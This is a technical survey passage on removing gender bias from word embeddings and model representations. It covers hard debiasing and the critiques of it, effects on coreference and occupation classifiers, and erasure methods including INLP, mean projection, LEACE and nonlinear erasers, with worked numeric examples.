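In an example with invented numbers, the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0), "grandmother" is (0.48, 0.8, 0.36) and "grandfather" is (−0.48, 0.8, −0.36). Equalizing replaces the parts of both vectors outside g with their average, (0, 0.8, 0). It then sets the gender components to 0.6 and −0.6 so that each vector has length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0). If "babysit" is (0, 0.6, 0.8) after neutralizing, its cosine similarity is 0.768 with "grandmother" and 0.192 with "grandfather" before equalizing,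 and 0.48 with both afterward.

Equalizing also erases differences that some applications need. For example, English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and a language model should reflect this difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a variant called soft debiasing. It applies one linear transformation to all words, chosen to minimize the sum of two terms. The first is the change in the dot products between words, and the second is what remains of the neutral words' components along the gender direction, multiplied by a weight λ. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralizing. They used λ = 0.2 and found soft debiasing less effective at removing stereotypes.

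### Who decides which words are neutral

Bolukbasi and colleagues chose the exempt words by hand. From a vocabulary of 26,377 words, they collected those whose dictionary definitions mention a word such as "female" or "brother", then picked 218 that they considered clearly gender-specific, including "beard", "feminism", "housewife" and "diva". They describe the choice as partly subjective and note that some women have beards. When in doubt, they called a word neutral, so "vest" is neutral even though its definition mentions men.

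A linear classifier then extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the full embedding. Its F1 score was 0.627. Its accuracy of over 99% means little, because labeling every word neutral would have been 99.2% accurate.

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019), Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst found that the extended list contains "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait". In an embedding trained on Wikipedia, they found that debiasing with this list preserved 80.0% of the strongly gendered analogies that were stereotyped but only 16.5% of those that were appropriate, the opposite of the aim. They attributed this result to the list rather than the projection.

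Their alternative does not need a list of neutral words. It estimates one direction from pairs such as "man" and "woman" and a second from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife". It debiases a word only if the word's component along the second direction is larger than its component along the first. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The comparison somewhat favors their rule, because the rule uses stereotyped analogies of the same kind as those in the test.

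Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, avoided the choice by projecting g out of every word. They ranked professions by similarity to a set of male words, then by similarity to a set of female words. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.798 in the original embedding, 0.917 after hard debiasing and 0.996 after projecting g out of every word. The score on a standard set of analogies fell from 0.623 to 0.561 with hard debiasing and to 0.565 with full projection, so exempting the gendered words did not protect performance on this benchmark.

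### Direct bias, indirect bias and the 2016 results

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished two kinds of bias. Direct bias is an association between a neutral word and explicitly gendered words, such as "nurse" being closer to "she" than to "he". They measure it by averaging over the set N of neutral words:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The exponent c sets how strictly the measure treats overlap with g. With c = 0, any overlap counts fully, and with c = 1, the measure is the average size of the overlap. For 327 occupations and c = 1, the result was 0.08. They regard this as substantial, although 300-dimensional vectors pointing in random directions would average about 0.046.

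Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that arises from gender, such as "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football". It is measured as the share of the two words' similarity that disappears after projection and rescaling.

Neither measure can detect bias that remains after hard debiasing. Once the neutral words have no component along g, their direct bias is zero. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so their indirect bias is zero too. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth for indirect bias and offered an example instead. Before debiasing, the five occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football" included "receptionist" and "waitress". Afterward, neither was in the top five, which now included "infielder" and "major leaguer", and "bookkeeper" had dropped from second place to fourth.

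To test for direct bias, a program searched for word pairs whose vector difference was most nearly parallel to "she" minus "he", and ten crowd workers rated each of the top 150 pairs. For 19% of the pairs from the original embedding, including "nurse" and "surgeon", most of the workers saw a gender stereotype. After hard debiasing, the figure was 6%. The number of pairs they considered appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", stayed about the same.

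Much of this drop results from how the test works. After hard debiasing, "she" minus "he" lies entirely along g, while the difference between two neutral words has no component along g. The cosine between these two differences is therefore zero, so the program can no longer output "nurse" and "surgeon", even if "nurse" is still close to other stereotypically female jobs. All nine pairs that a majority still judged stereotyped contain a word from the exempt list, such as "hostess" and "bartender" or "ballerina" and "dancer".

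Analogies are a questionable test of bias. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, argue that the way researchers implemented and used them exaggerated some biases and may have hidden others. One reason is that the usual search excludes the words in the question. For example, it cannot return "doctor" to complete "he is to doctor as she is to X". The original embedding returned "nurse" and the debiased one returned "physician".

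Ordinary performance barely changed in the 2016 tests:

| Embedding | Word similarity (first benchmark) | Word similarity (second benchmark) | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Soft debiasing | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

These benchmarks contain few questions about gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used 506 analogies about family words, such as "boy" is to "girl" as "nephew" is to "niece", which a debiased embedding should still solve. The best hard-debiased embedding got 27.1% of them wrong on news text, compared with 9.3% without debiasing, and 18.8% wrong on Wikipedia, compared with 8.7%. The method therefore removed some gender information that it was supposed to keep.

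### The experiments of Gonen and Goldberg

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for bias outside the gender direction. They took the Google News embedding before and after hard debiasing and excluded words that are gendered by definition. They labeled each remaining word's gender by its original component along "he" minus "she", then tested whether they could recover these labels from the debiased vectors, which no longer have that component.

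In the first experiment, they took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and used the k-means algorithm to sort them into two clusters by distance alone. Before debiasing, the clusters matched the male and female labels for 99.9% of the words. After debiasing, they still matched for 92.5%, where 50% would mean no relation.

The second experiment used the 5,000 most biased words. Gonen and Goldberg trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. Its accuracy was 98.25% with the original vectors and 88.88% with the debiased ones.

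They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbors had leaned male before debiasing. The correlation between this count and the word's original gender component was 0.741 before debiasing and 0.686 after. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg consider such links the real danger. A classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to reject applicants because of one stereotypically female word and then do the same for other such words, without using an explicit gender word.

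The leftover gender information is linearly recoverable, even though the classifier that detected it was nonlinear. With two clusters, k-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centers, so the boundary between the clusters is flat. A linear classifier could use the same boundary and match the 92.5% on those words. The technique's first premise, that one direction contains the gender information, is therefore false for this embedding.

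The figures do not measure how much unfair bias remains. The labels come from the embedding, not human judgment, and the experiments use the words that lean most strongly male or female. These include "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose link to women is not a stereotype. Hall Maudslay and colleagues add that some associations between words of the same leaning are innocent. "Engineer" and "car" both lean male, but they may be close simply because engineers build cars.

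The amount of bias that remains also varies. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) repeated the clustering with the same number of words. After hard debiasing, the clusters matched the original gender leaning for 74.3% of words in a word2vec embedding, the type Gonen and Goldberg used, and for 62.1% in a GloVe embedding. Part of the difference from Gonen and Goldberg's result may arise because Wang and colleagues did not rescale the vectors to length 1, a step that enlarges leftover traces of gender.

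### Why the clusters survive

Hard debiasing changes one of 300 dimensions, but the distances between neutral words depend on all of them. If two occupations have gender components of 0.08 and −0.08 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, their squared distance is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Projection reduces this by the square of the difference between the components, 0.16² = 0.0256, so the distance falls from 1.183 to 1.172, or about 1%. Words that share a stereotype have more similar gender components, so the distances between them change even less and they remain close to each other.

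Stereotyped words also differ from one another in ways that the ten word pairs do not capture. For example, if the line from the average male-leaning word to the average female-leaning word has a cosine of 0.6 with g, removing g shortens that line by only a fifth, and the two groups remain far apart.

Training helps produce these groups. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared how strongly words are associated with gender in Wikipedia's text and in a word2vec embedding trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength was about the same, 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450, and "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values mean female. They attribute the increase to shared contexts. An embedding places two words close together if they occur near the same other words, even if they seldom occur near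 each other. "Nurse" can therefore move toward "she" because both occur near many of the same words, and shared contexts also bring it closer to "receptionist".

Wang and colleagues also found that word frequency distorts the gender direction. When they doubled the number of sentences containing "boy" and retrained the embedding, the length of "boy" minus "girl" changed by 5.8%, while that of "man" minus "woman" changed by 1.8%. Their method, Double-Hard Debias, first projects out one of the embedding's main axes of variation, which they associate with frequency, and then applies hard debiasing. In the GloVe embedding, this lowered the match between clusters and gender from 62.1% to 55.5%. But they chose the axis by trying each candidate and keeping the one with the lowest clustering score, so the drop partly reflects that selection.

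### A proof that projection can work

In the same year as Gonen and Goldberg's criticism, Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. The proof concerns algorithms such as GloVe and the main version of word2vec, which implicitly approximate a table M whose entry M(w, x) records how strongly the words w and x occur together. Training gives each word a word vector and a context vector, and the dot product of w's word vector with x's context vector approximates M(w, x).

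Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to a pair such as "he" and "she" if M(w, he) = M(w, she), meaning that w occurs equally strongly with both. The argument then takes three steps:

1. If the dot products reproduce the table exactly, w is unbiased when its word vector is perpendicular to the difference between the context vectors of "he" and "she".
2. Under the same assumption, each context vector is a fixed multiple λ of the corresponding word vector. The difference between the two context vectors is then λ times the difference between the word vectors.
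3. Projection makes w perpendicular to the difference between the word vectors, so w is also perpendicular to the difference between the context vectors. The table rebuilt from the projected vectors has equal entries for "he" and "she".

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The embedding must reproduce the table without error. Real embeddings only approximate it, because 300 numbers per word are too few to fit every entry for a large vocabulary.
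- The developer must not rescale the vectors to length 1 before projecting, since the rescaled vectors may no longer reproduce the table.
- The projection must remove every difference between the listed pairs, not just their top principal component. With ten pairs this can mean ten directions, which the Gram-Schmidt process can make perpendicular.
- The result covers only the listed pairs. A word that is unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" may still be biased with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman".

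Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it violates the second and third conditions, so the theorem does not cover the embedding that Gonen and Goldberg tested. Even if it did, the two results would not conflict, because the theorem is about how often neutral words occur with listed gender words, while the clusters they found depend on how similar neutral words are to one another.

A small invented corpus shows how both can hold. Suppose "nurse", "nanny" and "mechanic" each occur twice with "he" and twice with "she". "Nurse" and "nanny" also each occur four times with "caring" and never with "engine", while "mechanic" occurs four times with "engine" and never with "caring". All three words are unbiased by the theorem's definition, but "nurse" and "nanny" have identical contexts, which differ from those of "mechanic". An embedding trained on this corpus would still group the two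 stereotypically female jobs.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues found the same in real text. One of their methods adds a second copy of the corpus with the words in 124 gender pairs swapped, so "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears with "man". Embeddings trained on the doubled text still clustered by gender, and the clusters weakened only when the researchers also swapped thousands of first names. The best version swaps words in a random half of the documents instead of adding a copy. It reduced a standard measure of cluster purity by 58% on news text and 39% on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia embeddings, a classifier still recovered the original gender leaning of 88.9% of the most biased words.

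Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that their fourth condition may explain Gonen and Goldberg's clusters. The theorem is correct, but its term "unbiased corpus" means something much narrower than readers would expect.

### Do debiased embeddings make applications fairer?

An embedding can help or harm people only through the systems that use it. The evidence on how debiasing affects those systems is mixed, and most of it comes from two tasks.

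The first is coreference resolution, working out what a pronoun refers to. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) built a test set called WinoBias with sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Each sentence also appears with the other pronoun. The score is the performance on stereotypical sentences minus the performance on the swapped ones, so an unbiased system would score zero (*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, 2024). Three kinds of system had an average score of 21.1 points. Using debiased embeddings and augmented training data together removed this difference, but because the two were combined, the result does not show what the embeddings contributed.

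Wang and colleagues changed only the embeddings. They trained the same neural system on several versions of GloVe and measured F1 in percentage points:

| Embedding | F1 on ordinary text | Gap without grammatical cues | Gap with grammatical cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| Hard debiasing | 66.2 | 19.7 | 2.3 |
| Hard debiasing of every word | 66.0 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 66.4 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

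Debiasing clearly helped here, with almost no loss in performance. WinoBias suits hard debiasing because it tests the link between a pronoun and an occupation, which is the direct bias the method targets. Reducing indirect bias seems to matter less for this task. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) found that methods aimed at direct bias did better on WinoBias than methods aimed at indirect bias. The method in *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) weakens the clusters but did not significantly reduce bias in coreference resolution.

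The second task is predicting a person's occupation from a biography. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) used 397,340 online biographies and 28 occupations. Bolukbasi was also the 2016 paper's lead author. To calculate their main measure, the true-positive gap, they compared the share of women in each occupation whom the classifier identified correctly with the share of men, then averaged the differences across occupations. They also trained a probe to predict gender from the classifier's last internal layer.

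| Input | Occupation accuracy | True-positive gap | Probe accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Original GloVe, gender words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Every word projected, pairs equalized | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |
| Every word projected, no equalizing | 81.5% | 0.103 | not reported |
| Pairs equalized, no projection | 81.7% | 0.080 | not reported |

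Hard debiasing made the classifier less fair. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the words that hard debiasing exempts, such as "he" and "she". About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original embedding their small gender components act as noise that obscures the exempt words. Hard debiasing removes this noise but leaves the exempt words unchanged, so the classifier can identify gender more easily and associate it with occupations.

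Projecting every word and equalizing the pairs avoids this. "He" and "she" become the same vector, which works like deleting them but keeps the information that a pronoun was there. The last two rows show that equalizing accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. Projection alone gave a larger gap than no debiasing, presumably because "he" and "she" still differed in the other dimensions. Prost and colleagues give no error ranges, so the difference between 0.091 and 0.103 may be chance, but the results don't suggest that projection was enough by itself.

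Developers also cannot rely on tests of the embedding to predict bias in an application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained hundreds of models in English and Spanish for coreference resolution and hate speech detection. They made the embeddings more or less biased, either by rebalancing the training text or by moving particular words closer together or further apart. They compared the bias of the applications with the embeddings' scores on the most common test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares the cosine similarities between sets of words. In coreference resolution, WEAT scores and application bias were moderately correlated for word2vec but not for another algorithm, fastText. No correlation held across all tasks and conditions, and some correlations were negative.

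WEAT is also flawed, because its results can depend on which words represent gender. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that it rates "door" as more male than "curtain" with "masculine" and "feminine" as the gender words, but as more female with "man" and "woman".

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left projection out of their experiments. They expected projection to improve WEAT scores without affecting applications, because it does not change the clusters. But in the two tasks above, hard debiasing reduced bias in coreference resolution and increased it in occupation prediction.

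### The move to contextual embeddings

All of these studies edited static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence. Around 2019, language processing began to shift to contextual embeddings, which models such as Google's BERT compute separately for every occurrence of a word. BERT gives "man" different vectors in "the old man" and "man the station". Large language models also compute contextual embeddings. They still start from a table with one fixed vector for each word or part of a word, but dozens of layers then combine each vector with information from the surrounding text.

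Debiasing the embedding table is therefore generally no longer enough, because later layers can bring gender back from the context. It can still matter in systems that combine static and contextual embeddings. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* combined debiased static embeddings with unedited contextual ones and concluded that the contextual ones did not need debiasing to reduce the explicit bias that WinoBias measures. If a model has only contextual representations, a developer has to estimate the bias direction from the model's internal vectors and either project it out each time the model runs or build the projection into the model's weights.

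## Which direction to remove, and what its removal guarantees

Methods for debiasing word embeddings estimated the gender direction from a short list of word pairs. A biography or an X-ray has no counterpart that differs only in gender, but developers often have examples labeled with the protected attribute. They can use these to estimate the bias direction from either the difference between the groups' average representations or the weights of a probe that predicts the attribute. Projecting out the mean difference once is enough to stop linear models from learning to predict the attribute, but projecting out a probe's weights once generally is not.

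### Three estimates of the bias direction

A direction computed from word pairs requires no further labels and is easy to interpret. But a few pairs cannot capture every way the groups differ, which is one reason Gonen and Goldberg still found gender clusters after hard debiasing.

The other two estimates use all the labeled examples, but they can differ. Suppose a representation has two features, and two equally large groups have averages of (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). The mean difference is b = (1, 2). Within each group, the features vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4.

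The best linear probe divides each feature's gap by its variance, which gives the weights w = (1/1, 2/4) = (1, 0.5). The second feature has the larger gap, but it is noisier, so the probe gives it less weight. If the features are correlated, the weights are w = Σ⁻¹b, where Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of the features' variances and covariances.

Projecting out w removes only part of the mean difference. The dot product of b and w is 2, and that of w with itself is 1.25, so what remains is

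(1, 2) − (2/1.25)(1, 0.5) = (1, 2) − (1.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, 1.2)

The remaining difference is still 60% as long as the original. If the features are normally distributed, the best probe identifies the right group 76% of the time before the projection, and a retrained probe is still right 64% of the time afterward. Projecting out b instead makes the two averages identical and reduces a retrained probe's accuracy to 50%. The two directions are the same if all features have the same variance within groups and are uncorrelated, which is rare in trained representations.

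A linear support vector machine, the main classifier that Ravfogel and colleagues used for INLP, has a further weakness as a probe. It finds the boundary with the widest gap between the groups, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the outer points of each group determine this boundary. Points deep inside a group can shift without changing the probe's weights, but their positions strongly affect how well a new classifier can separate the groups after the projection.

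### Linear guardedness and its proof

Linear guardedness formalizes the idea that no linear model can recover the attribute Z. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition used here. A representation linearly guards Z if no linear predictor w·x + c has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss.

A loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. It is convex if the average penalty for several scores is always at least the penalty for their average. Squared error is convex, and so are the losses used to train logistic regression and support vector machines.

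For an attribute with two values, linear guardedness holds exactly when the two groups have the same average representation. The proof has two halves.

**Equal averages imply guardedness.** Any linear predictor's average score within a group equals its score for the group's average representation. If both groups have the same average representation, they therefore have the same average score, s. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each group is at least the loss from giving everyone in that group the score s. The predictor therefore does no better than the constant s, and so no better than the best constant.

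**Unequal averages rule it out.** Here it is enough to find one convex loss and one linear predictor that beats every constant. Code Z as 1 or 0, let p be the share of cases with Z = 1, and use squared error. The best constant is p, and its expected loss is p(1 − p). Now predict p + t b·(x − m), where m is the overall average and t is a small positive number. If V is the variance of b·x, the expected loss becomes

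p(1 − p) − 2t p(1 − p)(b·b) + t²V

If b is not zero, the second term is negative and outweighs the third when t is small enough, so the new predictor has a lower loss than the constant one. In the example, the best t lowers the loss from 0.25 to about 0.18.

Belrose and colleagues prove the result for any number of groups and show that it is equivalent to every feature having zero covariance with the attribute.

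By the theorem, an affine map x' = Px + c achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pb = 0, because it turns the mean difference b into Pb. The only single direction whose removal satisfies this condition is b. With k groups, the developer has to remove all of the independent mean differences, of which there are up to k − 1. These are rarely perpendicular, so the Gram-Schmidt process can be used to orthogonalize them before they are projected out.

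### Equal averages do not mean equal decisions

Linear guardedness doesn't rule out an accurate linear classifier, because the guarantee covers only convex losses and accuracy isn't one. Suppose that one feature is left after erasure. Everyone in group A has the value 0, while 90% of group B have −1 and 10% have 9. Both averages are 0, so the feature linearly guards the group, and logistic regression trained on it gives everyone the same score. Yet a rule that assigns values below −0.5 to B and the rest to A is right for everyone in A and 90% of B, which is 95% of people if the groups are equally large.

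Belrose and colleagues show that under linear guardedness every linear score has the same average in each group. They call this fairness property statistical parity, and it is the version of demographic parity that compares average scores. Equal averages do not ensure equal selection rates. In the same example, selecting everyone above −0.5 would accept all of A and 10% of B.

A few extreme points can distort an average, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed a second method that replaces each group's mean with its Tukey median, the deepest point in the group. A point's depth is the smallest number of the group's points that a flat boundary through it can leave on one side. They prove that after the difference between the two medians is projected out, any linear classifier must make at least a certain number of errors.

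For vectors of 300 numbers, the minimum in the worst case is only about one error per 301 members of the smaller group, but they prove that no single projection can guarantee substantially more. Finding the Tukey median takes a great deal of computation in high dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

### INLP: repeating the projection

To remove the leftover difference, INLP trains one probe after another and projects out each probe's weight directions, until a new probe does no better than guessing the majority group. In the two-feature example, the second round would remove the only remaining direction, leaving no information in the representation. Real representations have more dimensions, but each round still removes one when there are two groups. With k groups, a probe has k weight vectors, so a round can remove up to k dimensions.

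Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors, using probes that distinguished male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" in the embedding.

The guardedness theorem suggests instead that INLP needed so many directions because each round removed one that only partly overlapped with the differences between group means. Those differences span one direction for two groups and at most two for three groups, so removing one or two directions would have been enough to stop linear probes.

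The loss of dimensions is easiest to see for attributes with many values. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, with 18 categories, from one layer at a time of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, while their own method, LEACE, removed 17. After INLP, a classifier still did better than guessing the most common category.

The experiment was designed to find where BERT relies on part of speech by erasing that information and measuring how much its word predictions worsened. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of erasure method changed the conclusion. When an edit removes almost half the dimensions, much of the damage may be unrelated to the erased attribute.

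### Mean projection: one step instead of many

Haghighatkhah and colleagues named mean projection and compared it with INLP in the original INLP experiments on gender. Mean projection needed only one projection for two groups, where INLP needed 10 to 15, and it changed each word's nearest neighbors less. A nonlinear classifier recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after INLP, so removing more dimensions gave no extra protection against that classifier.

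Similarities between word vectors correlated better with human judgments on the SimLex-999 benchmark after INLP than after mean projection (0.489 against 0.373). INLP also had scores closer to zero on two of three WEAT tests of bias. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvements by following mean projection with projections along random directions. The better scores are therefore a side effect of losing dimensions, not evidence that INLP removed more gender information. This is another reason to distrust WEAT as a measure of successful debiasing.

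Three of INLP's inventors also looked for a way to remove fewer directions. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel and colleagues treat erasure as a game in which one player picks a projection that removes a fixed number of directions, and the other picks the linear predictor that best recovers the attribute from what is left. The best projection makes the strongest predictor as weak as possible.

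"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" solves the game exactly for linear regression. The right direction to remove is the covariance between the features and the attribute, whereas the first round of INLP removes the direction of the regression weights. For an attribute with two values, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the two groups' means, so the solution is mean projection.

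"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" finds no exact solution for classification, so it introduces R-LACE, an algorithm that alternates between improving the predictor and improving the projection. R-LACE allows partial projections during the search because the set of exact ones is hard to search. The later guardedness theorem makes this search unnecessary for defeating predictors with convex losses, because the mean difference is already known.

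### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

Mean projection moves each vector to the nearest point perpendicular to b. Linear guardedness requires only that the two averages match, so the edited vectors need not be perpendicular to b. LEACE uses this freedom to change the data less than mean projection does.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with four points. The first feature is 1 or −1 and has nothing to do with the protected attribute. The second feature equals the first plus 1 in one group and the first minus 1 in the other:

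| Group | Original | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| A | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Mean projection sets the second feature to zero, which also deletes its harmless part. LEACE restores that part from the first feature. Neither result reveals the group, but the average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

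The general procedure starts by subtracting the overall average and whitening the data, which means rescaling and mixing the features until each has a variance of 1 and none are correlated. LEACE then projects out the mean difference in this whitened space and reverses the whitening. For an attribute with two values, these steps simplify to

x' = x − ((w·(x − m))/(w·b)) b

where m is the overall average and w = Σ⁻¹b is the weight vector of the best linear probe. The formula combines two of the estimates from the start. The mean difference b sets the direction in which each vector moves, and the probe's score sets how far. Mean projection moves vectors along the same direction, but it sets the distance by their component along b.

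In the running example, b = (1, 2), w = (1, 0.5) and m = (0, 0). For x = (0, 2), mean projection subtracts 0.8b and gives (−0.8, 0.4), while LEACE subtracts 0.5b and gives (−0.5, 1). The LEACE result is perpendicular to w instead of b. LEACE is an oblique projection here because the vectors do not move at right angles to the line on which they land.

The table compares the edits across the whole example. The accuracies assume features that follow bell curves.

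| Edit | Vectors move along | Remaining mean difference | Average squared change | Retrained linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out probe weights | (1, 0.5) | (−0.6, 1.2) | 2.40 | 64% |
| Mean projection | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 4.65 | 50% |
| LEACE | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 3.75 | 50% |
| Oracle LEACE | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 1.25 | 50% |

Belrose and colleagues prove that no affine map achieves linear guardedness with a smaller average squared change than LEACE. Oracle LEACE, in the last row, makes a smaller edit because it also uses each individual's protected attribute. It amounts to residualization with the overall average added back.

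LEACE and mean projection are the same when whitening changes nothing. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, proves this for representations with zero mean, unit variances and no correlations.

### When the choice between them matters

For an attribute with two values, both methods discard the same information. In the running example, each leaves one usable number, 2x₁ − x₂. Mean projection stores it as 0.2(2x₁ − x₂) times (2, −1), and LEACE stores it as 0.25(2x₁ − x₂) times (1, −2). A retrained linear classifier can adjust its weights to either form. The same holds in any number of dimensions. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that erasers that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions from linear models, provided the models are fully retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights).

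The choice does matter for other models:

- **Fixed models.** Suppose an existing classifier uses only the second feature. For x = (0, 2), its score was 2. It falls to 1 after LEACE and to 0.4 after mean projection.
- **Regularized models.** The penalty depends on how large the features are, and the two edits leave them with different sizes.
- **Methods based on distance or cosine similarity.** The edits leave different distances and angles between vectors, so clusters and nearest neighbors can differ.
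- **Neural networks.** A retrained network could in principle undo the difference, but training may still lead to a different solution.

The later layers of a language model are a fixed model of this kind. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of seven language models. They worked from the first layer to the last, because an edit at one layer changes the next layer's input. For comparison they used SAL, which matches mean projection for two groups but also handles more than two.

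LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Predicting each word from its frequency alone would score 2.90, so the model with SAL did worse than one that ignores context. Erasing random directions had no measurable effect on this model. SAL also omits the constant that preserves the overall average, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of oblique projection.

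The one practical drawback of LEACE is that it can lengthen vectors. In the running example, it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −1), which is about 12% longer. In some models, the vectors grew until the output was no longer a valid number. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending the LEACE matrix with that of the perpendicular projection. Both matrices send the mean differences to zero, so any blend of them does too, and the guarantee still holds.

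### New data and nonlinear models

The guarantees apply to the data the developer used to fit the eraser. The mean difference in a sample is never exactly that of the population, so a small mean difference reappears in new data. He et al. show that its squared length, measured in whitened coordinates, grows in proportion to the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples.

As a rough estimate, with n examples split equally between two groups, each group average has an error variance of 2/n per whitened feature, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 4/n. Over 768 features, this adds up to 3,072/n. With 10,000 examples, the groups would be about 0.55 standard deviations apart along the worst direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. With 93,000 examples, the AUROC would be 0.55.

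He and colleagues measured this on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling", which stood in for protected attributes. They tested 85 pairings of a task label with an attribute to erase, using 768-dimensional image representations from four pretrained models. They fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained models on a second set to recover the erased attribute, and tested those models on a third. The table shows the range of averages across the four pretrained models.

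| Attempt to recover the erased attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained and tested on the fitting data | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, new data | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, new data | 0.863–0.903 |

A fully trained linear probe must score exactly 0.5 on data that LEACE has equalized, so a developer who audits an eraser on its own fitting data will always see a perfect result. The first row is therefore not evidence of success. The second row is close to what sampling error would produce from roughly 93,000 fitting images per eraser. The match is inexact because many attributes are much rarer than 50% and the probe has to learn the leftover direction from its own sample.

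The third row shows the serious problem, which more data would not solve. Two groups can have the same average but differ in their spread or in how their features combine, and a neural network can learn these differences. Nonlinear classifiers recovered gender from word vectors this way after INLP and mean projection.

Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier can recover the removed attribute from the probabilities produced by a linear classifier with several classes, because turning scores into probabilities is a nonlinear step. Guardedness over a whole dataset also does not ensure guardedness within a subset, such as people with the same task label.

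### Nonlinear erasers

Equalizing averages extends to nonlinear models if the averages include nonlinear features. Suppose half of group A has the value 1 and half has −1, while everyone in group B has 0. Both averages are 0, but the average of the squared values is 1 in A and 0 in B. Matching the averages of squares and products as well would stop quadratic predictors, and an extension of LEACE does this.

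A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and it lets a program compare the averages of infinitely many nonlinear features without computing each one. With the common Gaussian kernel, all these averages match only if the two groups have identical distributions, in which case no model of any kind could recover the attribute. It is difficult to make the distributions identical using a finite sample and without destroying the other information in the representations.

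*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) also uses a perpendicular projection, but its method, LEOPARD, searches for one that makes the groups' distributions as similar as possible, as measured by Gaussian kernels. Its stronger version first removes the differences between group means, because the kernel search alone sometimes missed them. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD has no formal guarantee, since the search may end before the distributions match.

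Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead train a nonlinear encoder in repeated rounds to reduce a kernel measure of dependence on the attribute. A supervised version also uses task labels to decide what to keep. Using too few steps can lose useful features, and too much preliminary training can produce complex representations in which the kernel measure no longer detects the attribute well.

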